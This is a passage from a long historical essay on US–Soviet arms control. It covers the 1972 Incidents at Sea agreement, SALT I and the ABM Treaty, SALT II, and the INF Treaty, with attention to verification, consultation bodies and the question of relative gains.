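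During the first year, the navies worked out a set of special ship-to-ship signals to supplement the international code that merchant crews use. These let captains without a common language tell each other what they were about to do. Until then, each captain had been inferring the other's intentions from how his ship moved, which was the most basic cause of accidents.

The first yearly review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973, and on 22 May the two governments signed a protocol in which each promised not to make mock attacks on the other's non-military ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both sides had found that the agreement would work better if it protected these ships too.

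### How the navies handled complaints

When a crew reported a violation, its navy recorded the details and decided whether to pursue the complaint. The US Navy gave the complaints it pursued to the Soviet naval attaché, an officer at the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviet Navy gave its complaints to the American naval attaché in Moscow. Unresolved complaints went on the agenda of the next yearly review, which alternated between Washington and Moscow.

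The navies kept these exchanges private. According to Winkler's 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the staff of the American chief of naval operations had a stamp for documents that only the two sides were to see. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and saying the pilot would be punished. The diplomat considered this unheard of in arms control. The admiral is unlikely to have said it if he had expected the press to report it.

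Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation in 1973, tried to set that tone from the beginning. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Weinel told his officers to take no interest in Soviet secrets, to listen as much as they talked, and to accept that the Russians might be right. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was.

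Both navies changed their behaviour as a result of the reviews. In 1983 John Lehman, the American secretary of the Navy, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, his officers raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". Lehman strongly advocated a larger fleet to use against the Soviet Union and had no obvious reason to flatter it. The US Navy changed its procedures after the Soviet side objected to the way American fighters closed in on Soviet bombers approaching American exercises. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* quotes remarks about both changes.

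### Did incidents become rarer?

Writers usually cite a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes these figures from an article by a retired American admiral. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Pedrozo goes further and writes that for forty years the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling between the two forces.

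The drop in Winkler's own lists is less impressive. Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea* reports that the book lists about 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, and more than 300 incidents from 1972 onwards. That averages about nine a year before the agreement and about seven a year from then until 2016, when the book ends. The later figure also includes incidents with the Chinese navy, so the American–Russian rate is lower.

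The two sets of numbers cannot be measuring the same thing. If there were 100 incidents a year before 1972, three such years would exceed Winkler's total for 27 years. His earlier list probably contains the encounters serious enough to leave a trace in the archives, while after 1972 crews had a form to fill in and a yearly meeting to prepare for. An agreement that makes people report incidents can raise the count even as the sea becomes safer. Counts can also be too low with an agreement in place. In March 2022 the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), an order to the fleet, warned that crews were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened the American position at the yearly talks. It reminded them to report violations within 15 days and to include doubtful cases.

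The counts alone therefore prove little, but other evidence also suggests an improvement. McKinney accepts, based on Winkler's account, that incidents became less severe as well as less frequent. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. Better relations may explain part of the decline in the early 1970s, but they cannot explain why Lehman was still praising the agreement in 1983, when relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

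### The *Harlan County*, KAL 007 and the Black Sea

In the spring of 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April, and then two more. The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the chief of naval operations, considered postponing it.

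M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the review, because Moscow could then claim that Washington had broken the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. The review was also the place to complain about violations, and the Americans now had eight to raise. His argument prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow on time, though it turned down the lavish social programme outside the capital. This offended the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that it wasn't the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

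The agreement failed to protect the *Harlan County*, but it gave the US Navy a reason to keep talking when many in Washington wanted to cut off contact.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 west of Sakhalin after the passenger plane had strayed into Soviet airspace. American and Japanese ships searched for the wreck, and the Soviet Navy got in their way. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who took part in the next review, in 1984, called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the agreed channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and said that they did. At the review, Kurth found the Soviets open about what had happened and anxious to restore confidence.

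All of this testimony comes from American officers, who had reason to be proud of the result, and no Soviet account is available for comparison. Still, the case is stronger than that of 1980. The Soviet Union had much to hide at the crash site and was being condemned by most of the world, and its navy apparently stopped anyway. The reviews also resumed after a delay in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger moved the May meeting to November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany.

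The Black Sea incident of 12 February 1988 was different because the two governments disagreed about the law. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross a country's coastal waters as long as they do not harm that country. The Soviet Union held that warships needed permission. To challenge that claim, the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* sailed without permission through Soviet waters off Crimea, and two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped them.

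The agreement did not cover the waters the ships were in, but the two sides could still discuss the voyages at the yearly review. That summer, a Soviet admiral complained that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. On 23 September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two governments issued a joint statement that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission.

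Pedrozo presents this as a Soviet change of position that came easily because both countries had large fleets and wanted access to the world's oceans. McKinney sees a trade in which Moscow publicly accepted the American reading of the law and Washington tacitly stopped sending warships to demonstrate it. The two accounts are compatible, but McKinney's better explains why Moscow would give up in writing a position it had defended with frigates the year before.

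### Explanations of its success

In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), an early study of the agreement, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones attributed its success to both navies' interest in avoiding accidents and to the professional, unpublicised way their officers dealt with violations. Winkler gives a similar explanation but puts more weight on procedure. He considers the attaché channel and the yearly review essential to the agreement's survival because they kept complaints with naval officers and away from foreign ministries. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) also points to the people involved, noting that some of the officers who managed the agreement had commanded, or might later command, the ships that had to obey it.

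The rules also needed no inspectors. When a pilot made a mock attack, the target's crew saw it and could photograph it. The same fleets would meet again within weeks, so a navy that harassed its rival could expect the same treatment.

Besides safety, prestige gave the Soviet Navy a reason to comply. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while Soviet officers valued it politically because it set them apart from the other Soviet services. Soviet naval officers dealt directly with the US Navy as equals, and the Soviet army had nothing comparable. This prestige was a relative gain for Moscow, but the United States gave up little by granting it, and Soviet admirals stood to lose it if the agreement collapsed.

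Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is much less impressed. In *Beyond Competition*, a talk for the Wilson Center, he used American government records to argue that each government cared more about reducing incidents in the way that best suited its other strategic and tactical aims than about joining forces against a shared danger. In his view, the agreement only changed the form of their confrontation, without easing the tension between them.

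The negotiations support the first part of Zhang's argument. The Soviet proposal on distances and the American refusal to discuss submarines both protected military advantages, and each navy would have been glad to restrict what the other did best. Neither had to accept a rule that limited it much, which is probably why both could sign. His second claim, about tension, is correct, since rivalry continued at sea, including in 1988 in coastal waters that the rules did not cover. But it is unfair as a criticism, because the negotiators had set out to stop ships from colliding, not to end the Cold War. Confrontations are much less likely to kill anyone when ships follow each other at a safe distance than when they ram each other.

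### The agreement with Russia today

Russia inherited the agreement from the Soviet Union. The US Navy broke off regular contact with the Russian navy after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but the reviews continued, as Copp (2016) reported in *Stars and Stripes*. US European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) records meetings in Moscow in June 2016 and in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, and the US Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records another in Moscow a year later.

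Russian pilots were meanwhile testing the rules. In April 2016 two Su-24 attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In February 2017 another Su-24 flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots, fast enough to cover that distance in less than a second. Moss thinks cases like these strengthen the old Soviet argument for fixed distances. American captains have a duty to defend their ships against an attacker who shows hostile intent, and nobody can say when a fast, low pass shows such intent. Radar and satellite navigation have made distances easy to measure, and modern sensors no longer need to be close to their target. But the US Navy has continued to prefer the Rules of the Road.

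The agreement survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The American order about underreporting, issued less than two weeks later, was written on the assumption that the yearly consultations would continue. Winkler noted that nobody was celebrating the fiftieth anniversary that May, but he thought the agreement existed for just such times. At the end of 2023 he said it was still in place.

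Russia has also continued to promote the model. Raynova's comparison covers eleven such agreements between Moscow and other governments, including Britain and Germany, and the United States later tried something similar with China. In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said that Moscow had repeatedly offered Denmark an agreement and that the Danes had ignored the offers, according to Kommersant's *Россия призвала Данию к соглашению о предотвращении военных инцидентов в Балтике* (2026). A Danish helicopter had recently flown close to a Russian corvette in the Baltic, and the corvette had fired signal rockets as a warning. The 1972 agreement does not mention signal rockets, but most later ones forbid ships to fire them towards the other side's aircraft.

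## SALT and the ABM Treaty, 1969–1979

The day after the two governments signed the naval agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty confined missile defences to a few sites, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which had opened in Helsinki in November 1969. It had hardly mattered whether one side gained more than the other from the hotline, but unequal gains from arms limits could decide which side was stronger. The negotiators spent years arguing over which side would benefit more, and officials in Washington argued about it among themselves.

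### Why both sides came to the table

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union was far behind and refused because a freeze would have locked in American superiority. Stephan Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American records to trace how this changed. By 1966 the Soviet Union was building underground missile silos faster than Washington had expected and had started on a missile defence around Moscow. Johnson proposed talks on both that December. When he pressed Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, the following summer, Kosygin kept changing the subject, because Soviet leaders wanted to catch up before they negotiated.

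The United States stopped adding missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. According to Russian Life (2007), the Soviet Union went from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500 during the talks alone, adding some 200 a year. A freeze would no longer leave Moscow permanently inferior, and it would now let Washington stop a rival that was still building.

Missile defence gave both sides another reason to talk. An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors at them, and an attacker can defeat it by sending more warheads than it has interceptors. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors that never miss. They can stop an attack by 100 single-warhead missiles, but if the enemy fits three warheads to each missile, 200 warheads get through, and the defender needs 200 more interceptors to stop them. The ability to overwhelm defences in this way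 was the main justification for the American MIRV programme, which Johnson had authorised in January 1965. Building defences therefore encouraged the other side to add warheads, which in turn encouraged more defences. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* notes that both governments also doubted whether the available systems were worth their cost.

Johnson nearly began arms talks with the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1968, but called them off after Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia that August. Nixon came to office wanting to restore American superiority, and planned a system called Safeguard with a dozen missile-defence sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on its first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. After years of war in Vietnam, Congress was unwilling to pay for a bigger arms race. An agreement could at least restrain Soviet programmes that the United States was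 unlikely to match.

### The terms of 1972

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each site could have up to 100 interceptors, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not form a regional defence. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help direct interceptors. The treaty had no expiry date.

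The ABM Treaty's equal limits took two years to negotiate, as the historian John Maurer recounts in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). In April 1970 the Americans proposed low and equal levels, and the Soviets accepted the idea at once. The Pentagon then began to think that Congress might fund four ABM sites after all, so in 1971 the American delegation asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, and later for two to one. The Soviets held out for equality until Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that they would accept nothing else.

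The Interim Agreement was openly unequal. These are the figures in the official American commentary, from the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021):

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, including those under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
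| Maximum number of submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum number of modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet land-based figure was an American estimate, and *SALT Treaties* puts the Soviet total ten lower. Neither side could start building new land-based silos. Each could add submarine launchers up to its maximum, but only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. The United States, for example, could reach 710 only by giving up 54 old land-based missiles, which would have kept its total at 1,710.

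Both governments could modernise their missiles but could not convert silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, and they agreed not to enlarge any silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. Washington wanted these rules because of the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. The agreement did not limit bombers, mobile missiles or the number of warheads on each missile.

### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

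The agreement left the Soviet Union with nearly 40 percent more launchers than the United States. American officials defended this partly by comparing the agreement with what would have happened without it. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points for answering critics, pointed out that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers. The United States therefore gave up nothing by accepting the freeze, which stopped the gap from growing. The notes conceded that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more either.

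The agreement's defenders also argued that launchers were the wrong thing to count. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with about 3,700 on Soviet missiles. That is roughly 3.5 warheads per American launcher and 1.6 per Soviet one. The United States also led in long-range bombers and had aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach the Soviet Union. Moscow had wanted to count those aircraft, but the agreement did not cover them.

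In 1972 the size of the two gains in Grieco's formula depended on whether one counted launchers or warheads. The Soviet Union led by some 650 launchers and the United States by 2,200 warheads, so neither side's generals had to admit that the other had done better. This made the agreement easier to sign, but the agreement would look good to Americans only as long as they had MIRVs and the Soviet Union did not.

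It was also hard to explain. Marshall Wright, an official who dealt with Congress, warned just before the signing that the argument about Soviet building programmes would convince only the most sophisticated 5 percent of Americans. He expected everyone else to ask why the United States had no programme of its own.

### Verification from space

SALT limited launchers instead of warheads because launchers were easier for the United States to monitor. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled SALT compliance for the United States, said at the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that American planners had turned from limits on missiles to limits on launchers around 1966 for this reason. Satellites can photograph a silo because it is a large hole in the ground that takes a long time to dig and cannot be moved. They cannot detect a spare missile stored in a shed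 or count the warheads under a nose cone.

The agreements relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which let each side check on the other without entering its territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede verification by deliberate concealment. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, no earlier treaty had banned such interference.

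Verification by satellite suited Moscow better than on-site inspection of its facilities. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviet Union treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. Soviet officials could not stop American satellites from passing overhead anyway, and the ban on interference protected Soviet satellites too.

Satellites could miss a small violation, but one that small would not have mattered much. According to *Time*'s essay *A New Approach to Arms Control*, the Nixon administration spent 1969 and 1970 studying how large a violation would have to be to matter strategically, and whether the Soviet Union could conceal one of that size. When each side has well over a thousand missiles, hiding twenty more would not let either side escape retaliation. Lipson's problem, that one betrayal in security can be fatal, is much less severe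 when both sides keep large forces. It would become severe again if they cut those forces to a few dozen missiles.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Satellite photographs need interpreting, so the ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could question the other about apparent violations. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner, a deputy and advisers from each country. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

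In 1973 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. If they were for missiles, they violated Article I of the Interim Agreement. The Soviet Union said they were hardened control posts for launching the missiles in nearby silos. The Americans kept asking questions through the Standing Consultative Commission and watching the sites. The new intelligence supported the Soviet explanation, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977. Without the commission, American officials would have had to choose between ignoring the silos and publicly, and wrongly, accusing the Soviet Union of cheating.

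The Soviet side had complaints too. From 1973, American crews working on the silos of Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, covered some of the silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The Soviets called this concealment. The Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather, but they reduced their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. In 1976, before the Americans had raised the subject, the Soviet side admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It agreed not to begin sea trials of any more submarines with replacement launchers until it had caught up.

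Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought that privacy had made these exchanges unusually candid, as it had at the naval reviews. The Soviet side protested when American newspapers reported supposed violations before a 1975 session. Buchheim and Graybeal were speaking while the Senate was considering SALT II, and both wanted to show that the commission worked. But the shelters are good evidence for their view, since the United States changed its practice while insisting it had done nothing wrong.

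The commission was much less useful when the two sides had never agreed on a rule. The Soviet delegation refused to define a "heavy" missile in the 1972 talks, so on the last day the American delegation announced its own definition. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than its older light missiles. The United States complained in 1975 but had to accept that the missile did not violate the Interim Agreement. The two sides did not agree on a definition until SALT II, which used a missile's launch weight and its throw-weight (the payload it can deliver).

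### The failure to ban MIRVs

The two sides had to agree on a MIRV ban before either had finished testing. Satellites and radars could detect the flight tests that a new multiple-warhead missile needed, but once the tests were over and the missiles were in their silos, nobody could tell from outside which ones carried several warheads. The United States began its tests in August 1968 and completed them in the summer of 1970.

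In the spring of 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no more launchers, no missiles with independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) and no missile defences. His agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9 missile by 1978, so that 400 of them could deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against American silos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a halt in testing meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviet side.

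The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both sides to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. In April 1970 the White House proposed a MIRV ban, but Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed it to fail. The proposal would have banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required on-site inspection, which they knew Moscow would refuse. The Soviet side responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and did not require on-site inspection.

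Each side proposed terms that would let it complete the stage of weapons development it still needed. The United States had done most of its tests, so its plan would have let it stockpile a working weapon that the Soviet Union had not yet tested. The Soviet plan would have let Soviet engineers catch up on testing while American factories were barred from producing the weapon. Neither side tried very hard to find a compromise.

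Inspection was probably not essential. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon that American intelligence could monitor a ban without it. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) also concludes that a ban on flight tests was feasible and that worries about verification were not decisive. Kieninger admits that whether Moscow would have agreed is an open question. The Soviet delegation did not bring up MIRVs at Helsinki in 1969, and Kissinger later wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints. Another Arms Control Wonk post (2009) calls this account a bit disingenuous, because something so important called for more than hints. The records that Kieninger cites weaken Kissinger's account further, because they show that Nixon had denied his own delegation the authority to raise MIRVs.

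The American lead in MIRVs lasted about four years. The Soviet Union began testing them in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. These missiles were bigger and more numerous than the American ones, so the launcher totals that had seemed harmless in 1972 now put the United States at a disadvantage. Kissinger had foreseen the problem in March 1973, when he told one of his negotiators that even equal numbers of MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again", the danger Jervis described a few years later. Washington had passed up a chance to make both countries safer in pursuit of a short-lived relative gain.

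### Equal numbers and SALT II

Many senators disliked the unequal totals. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a leading critic of the talks. The Jackson Amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of long-range forces than the Soviet Union. This standard was easy to defend in public, but it made bargaining harder because each total now had to look fair by itself. In the 1972 agreement, negotiators had been able to offset a Soviet lead in one weapon with an American lead in another.

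Kissinger tried such trades anyway. In May 1973 he suggested that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on its land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev flatly refused, and in private Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered to let the Soviet Union have more launchers if the United States could have more MIRVs. Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers of MIRVs.

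Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford met at Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed on equality throughout. The Federation of American Scientists gives the two main ceilings:

- 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side;
- 1,320 of these could carry MIRVs.

Brezhnev also gave up his demand for compensation for American aircraft based near the Soviet Union. Kieninger suggests that Brezhnev may have wanted to help Ford against critics in the United States, but Soviet motives remain unclear.

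The critics were not satisfied, because equal numbers of launchers still left the Soviet Union ahead in throw-weight. The two sides also disagreed about which weapons to count. The Soviet Union said its Backfire bomber lacked the range of a strategic weapon, and the United States did not want each of its cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft with a warhead) to count as a launcher. These disputes helped delay the treaty until June 1979. The Interim Agreement had expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would continue to observe it. In 1972 the United States had declared that the lack of a fuller treaty within five years could justify leaving the ABM Treaty, but it did not leave when that deadline passed.

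SALT II kept the Vladivostok ceilings and improved verification. The two governments agreed on a list of their forces by category and promised not to hide telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test, if this would impede verification. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any chance that the Senate would approve the treaty. But according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later Reagan said they would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said much the same. The United States dropped its commitment in 1986.

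The two countries broadly observed the limits for seven years without being legally bound by them, through one of the worst periods of the Cold War. The ceilings were high enough to be fairly easy to respect. Each side could also see the other's silos and resume building if the other broke the limits, which probably did more to preserve the arrangement than ratification would have.

### Competition or stability

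American officials disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that make it tempting to strike first) and advantage (keeping ahead of a dangerous rival). He argues that the ABM Treaty passed because it appealed both to people who wanted stability and to people who wanted advantage. Smith and William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought missile defences were dangerous whichever country had them. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and his deputy David Packard thought American electronics would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviet Union could build. They accepted low limits only because Congress would not pay for the system they wanted and a treaty would hold back the Soviet Union in the meantime.

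Laird and Packard also made sure that the treaty allowed for a later change of mind. It permitted a working site, testing at agreed ranges and research on new kinds of defence. A complete ban on deployment and testing would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating rather than lose the technology. Their allies insisted on a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were in danger, although Smith's camp and the Soviet delegation thought it unnecessary. Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* that a central American purpose in the talks as a whole was to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was strong. Kissinger came close to saying this in June 1972, when he told senators that the Interim Agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

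At the same briefing, though, he told them that more nuclear power no longer brought an equal gain in usable political strength, and that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to seek a decisive advantage. This argument for stability follows Jervis's reasoning about mutual vulnerability. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, offers the simpler explanation that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal as part of détente, their policy of easing tension with Moscow.

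The American records support Maurer on motives. American officials asked for four ABM sites to the Soviet Union's one and drafted a MIRV proposal for the Soviets to reject, so they were not thinking only of stability. That does not show that the agreements worked as their competitive supporters hoped. Whatever Laird intended, the ABM Treaty kept both countries open to retaliation for thirty years, which is what Smith had wanted. The Interim Agreement steered the competition towards technology, as Kissinger had said. Smith had also warned in 1969 that limiting only some weapons would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". But the Soviet Union caught up, and the OSD Historical Office, the Pentagon's history service, describes the Soviet missiles that followed, with their large payloads, better accuracy and MIRVs, as a real threat to Minuteman.

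The talks also fit poorly with Powell's theory that rivals worry less about relative gains when neither could win a war. Mutual vulnerability was enough to bring about an agreement, but Nixon still sought an advantage. He believed that American superiority had settled the Cuban missile crisis, so a lead seemed worth having for the next confrontation, even if neither side could use it to win a war.

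### How the limits ended

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and the Standing Consultative Commission could not settle the matter. The American delegation to the treaty's 1988 review was still under instructions to get Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down. National technical means had exposed the radar long before it could operate, but getting it removed took six years and a change of Soviet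 leadership.

The United States left the treaty when no comparable dispute was under way. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush said the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. He used the withdrawal clause that the advocates of advantage had insisted on thirty years earlier. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not respond with a crash programme.

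Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer than the ABM Treaty, and verification became more intrusive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) contrasts the 1972 agreements, which relied on satellites and other intelligence, with later treaties under which the two sides also declared their weapons and inspected each other's bases. The last of these, New START, was signed in 2010. It limited launchers and also deployed warheads, which the negotiators of 1972 had no means of checking. It expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Washington and Moscow had used its only permitted extension, of up to five years, in 2021, so they could have kept its limits in force only by negotiating a new agreement.

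## The INF Treaty, 1987–2019

SALT left each side with well over a thousand long-range missiles and relied on satellites to count the launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, went much further. By May 1991 their countries had destroyed all their declared ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, while inspectors from the other side watched. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. A government that cared about relative gains should have refused such terms, and Soviet leaders had refused a similar offer in 1981.

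### Missiles with short flight times

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its SS-4 and SS-5 missiles, which carried one warhead each, with the SS-20. According to the history of the talks in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the SS-20 carried three independently targetable warheads and had a range of 5,000 kilometres. It was also mobile, so crews could hide it and move it quickly. It could reach Western Europe and most of Asia, but no part of the United States except Alaska. West European governments worried that the United States might not risk its own cities to respond to an attack on Western Europe.

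Soviet leaders seem to have given these consequences little thought. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite Vitaly Kataev, an official in the Communist Party's defence industry department. He said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries decided to deploy the SS-20 without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

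NATO answered in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. The United States would negotiate, but from December 1983 it would also put 572 missiles in Western Europe. Of these, 464 would be cruise missiles, which fly slowly but too low for most radars to detect, and 108 would be Pershing IIs, fast ballistic missiles based in West Germany.

The Pershing II alarmed Moscow most because it could reach the Soviet Union in about ten minutes, while a missile from the United States took about half an hour. Soviet leaders feared that it could destroy their command posts before they could order retaliation. American specialists replied that it lacked the range and accuracy to do this, but Soviet leaders did not believe them, and Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". The SS-20 gave West European capitals just as little warning. In Jervis's terms, these weapons made it tempting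 to strike first, so eliminating them could make both sides safer.

### From the zero offer to the signing

On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missile deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its existing SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that the Americans who drafted the offer expected a refusal and wanted a strong opening position. The Soviet side proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. On 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

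The two governments resumed talks in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took office. In January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting with the intermediate-range missiles in Europe and half of each side's long-range forces. At Reykjavik, Iceland, that October, he and Reagan agreed to limit each side to 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, none of them in Europe. Gorbachev also stopped asking for British and French forces to count towards the limits. But he would sign only a package that also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against long-range missiles, and Reagan refused those limits.

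Gorbachev dropped this condition in February 1987. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued for the change in a memorandum, since declassified, mainly on the basis of American politics (National Security Archive, 2019). Reagan had less than two years left in office and the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened him, so Yakovlev thought the Soviet Union needed a bold initiative to get any agreement at all. The Politburo approved the change the day after the memorandum.

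In April the American secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted that the treaty also cover shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had hundreds of these in service, while the United States had none. Gorbachev offered to eliminate them as well. NATO endorsed this "double zero" in June, and in July Gorbachev extended it to missiles in Asia. The last obstacle was 72 West German Pershing IA missiles with American warheads. The United States refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons, so the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised separately to dismantle them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

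### What each side gave up

The treaty covered nuclear and conventional missiles alike, but only those launched from the ground. Both navies and air forces could keep missiles of the same range. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the number of missiles that each country destroyed:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (over 1,000 and up to 5,500 km) | 677 | 889 |
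| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

The gap in warheads was even larger, because 654 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s with three warheads each. The destroyed Soviet missiles could have carried about 3,150 warheads, and the American missiles 846.

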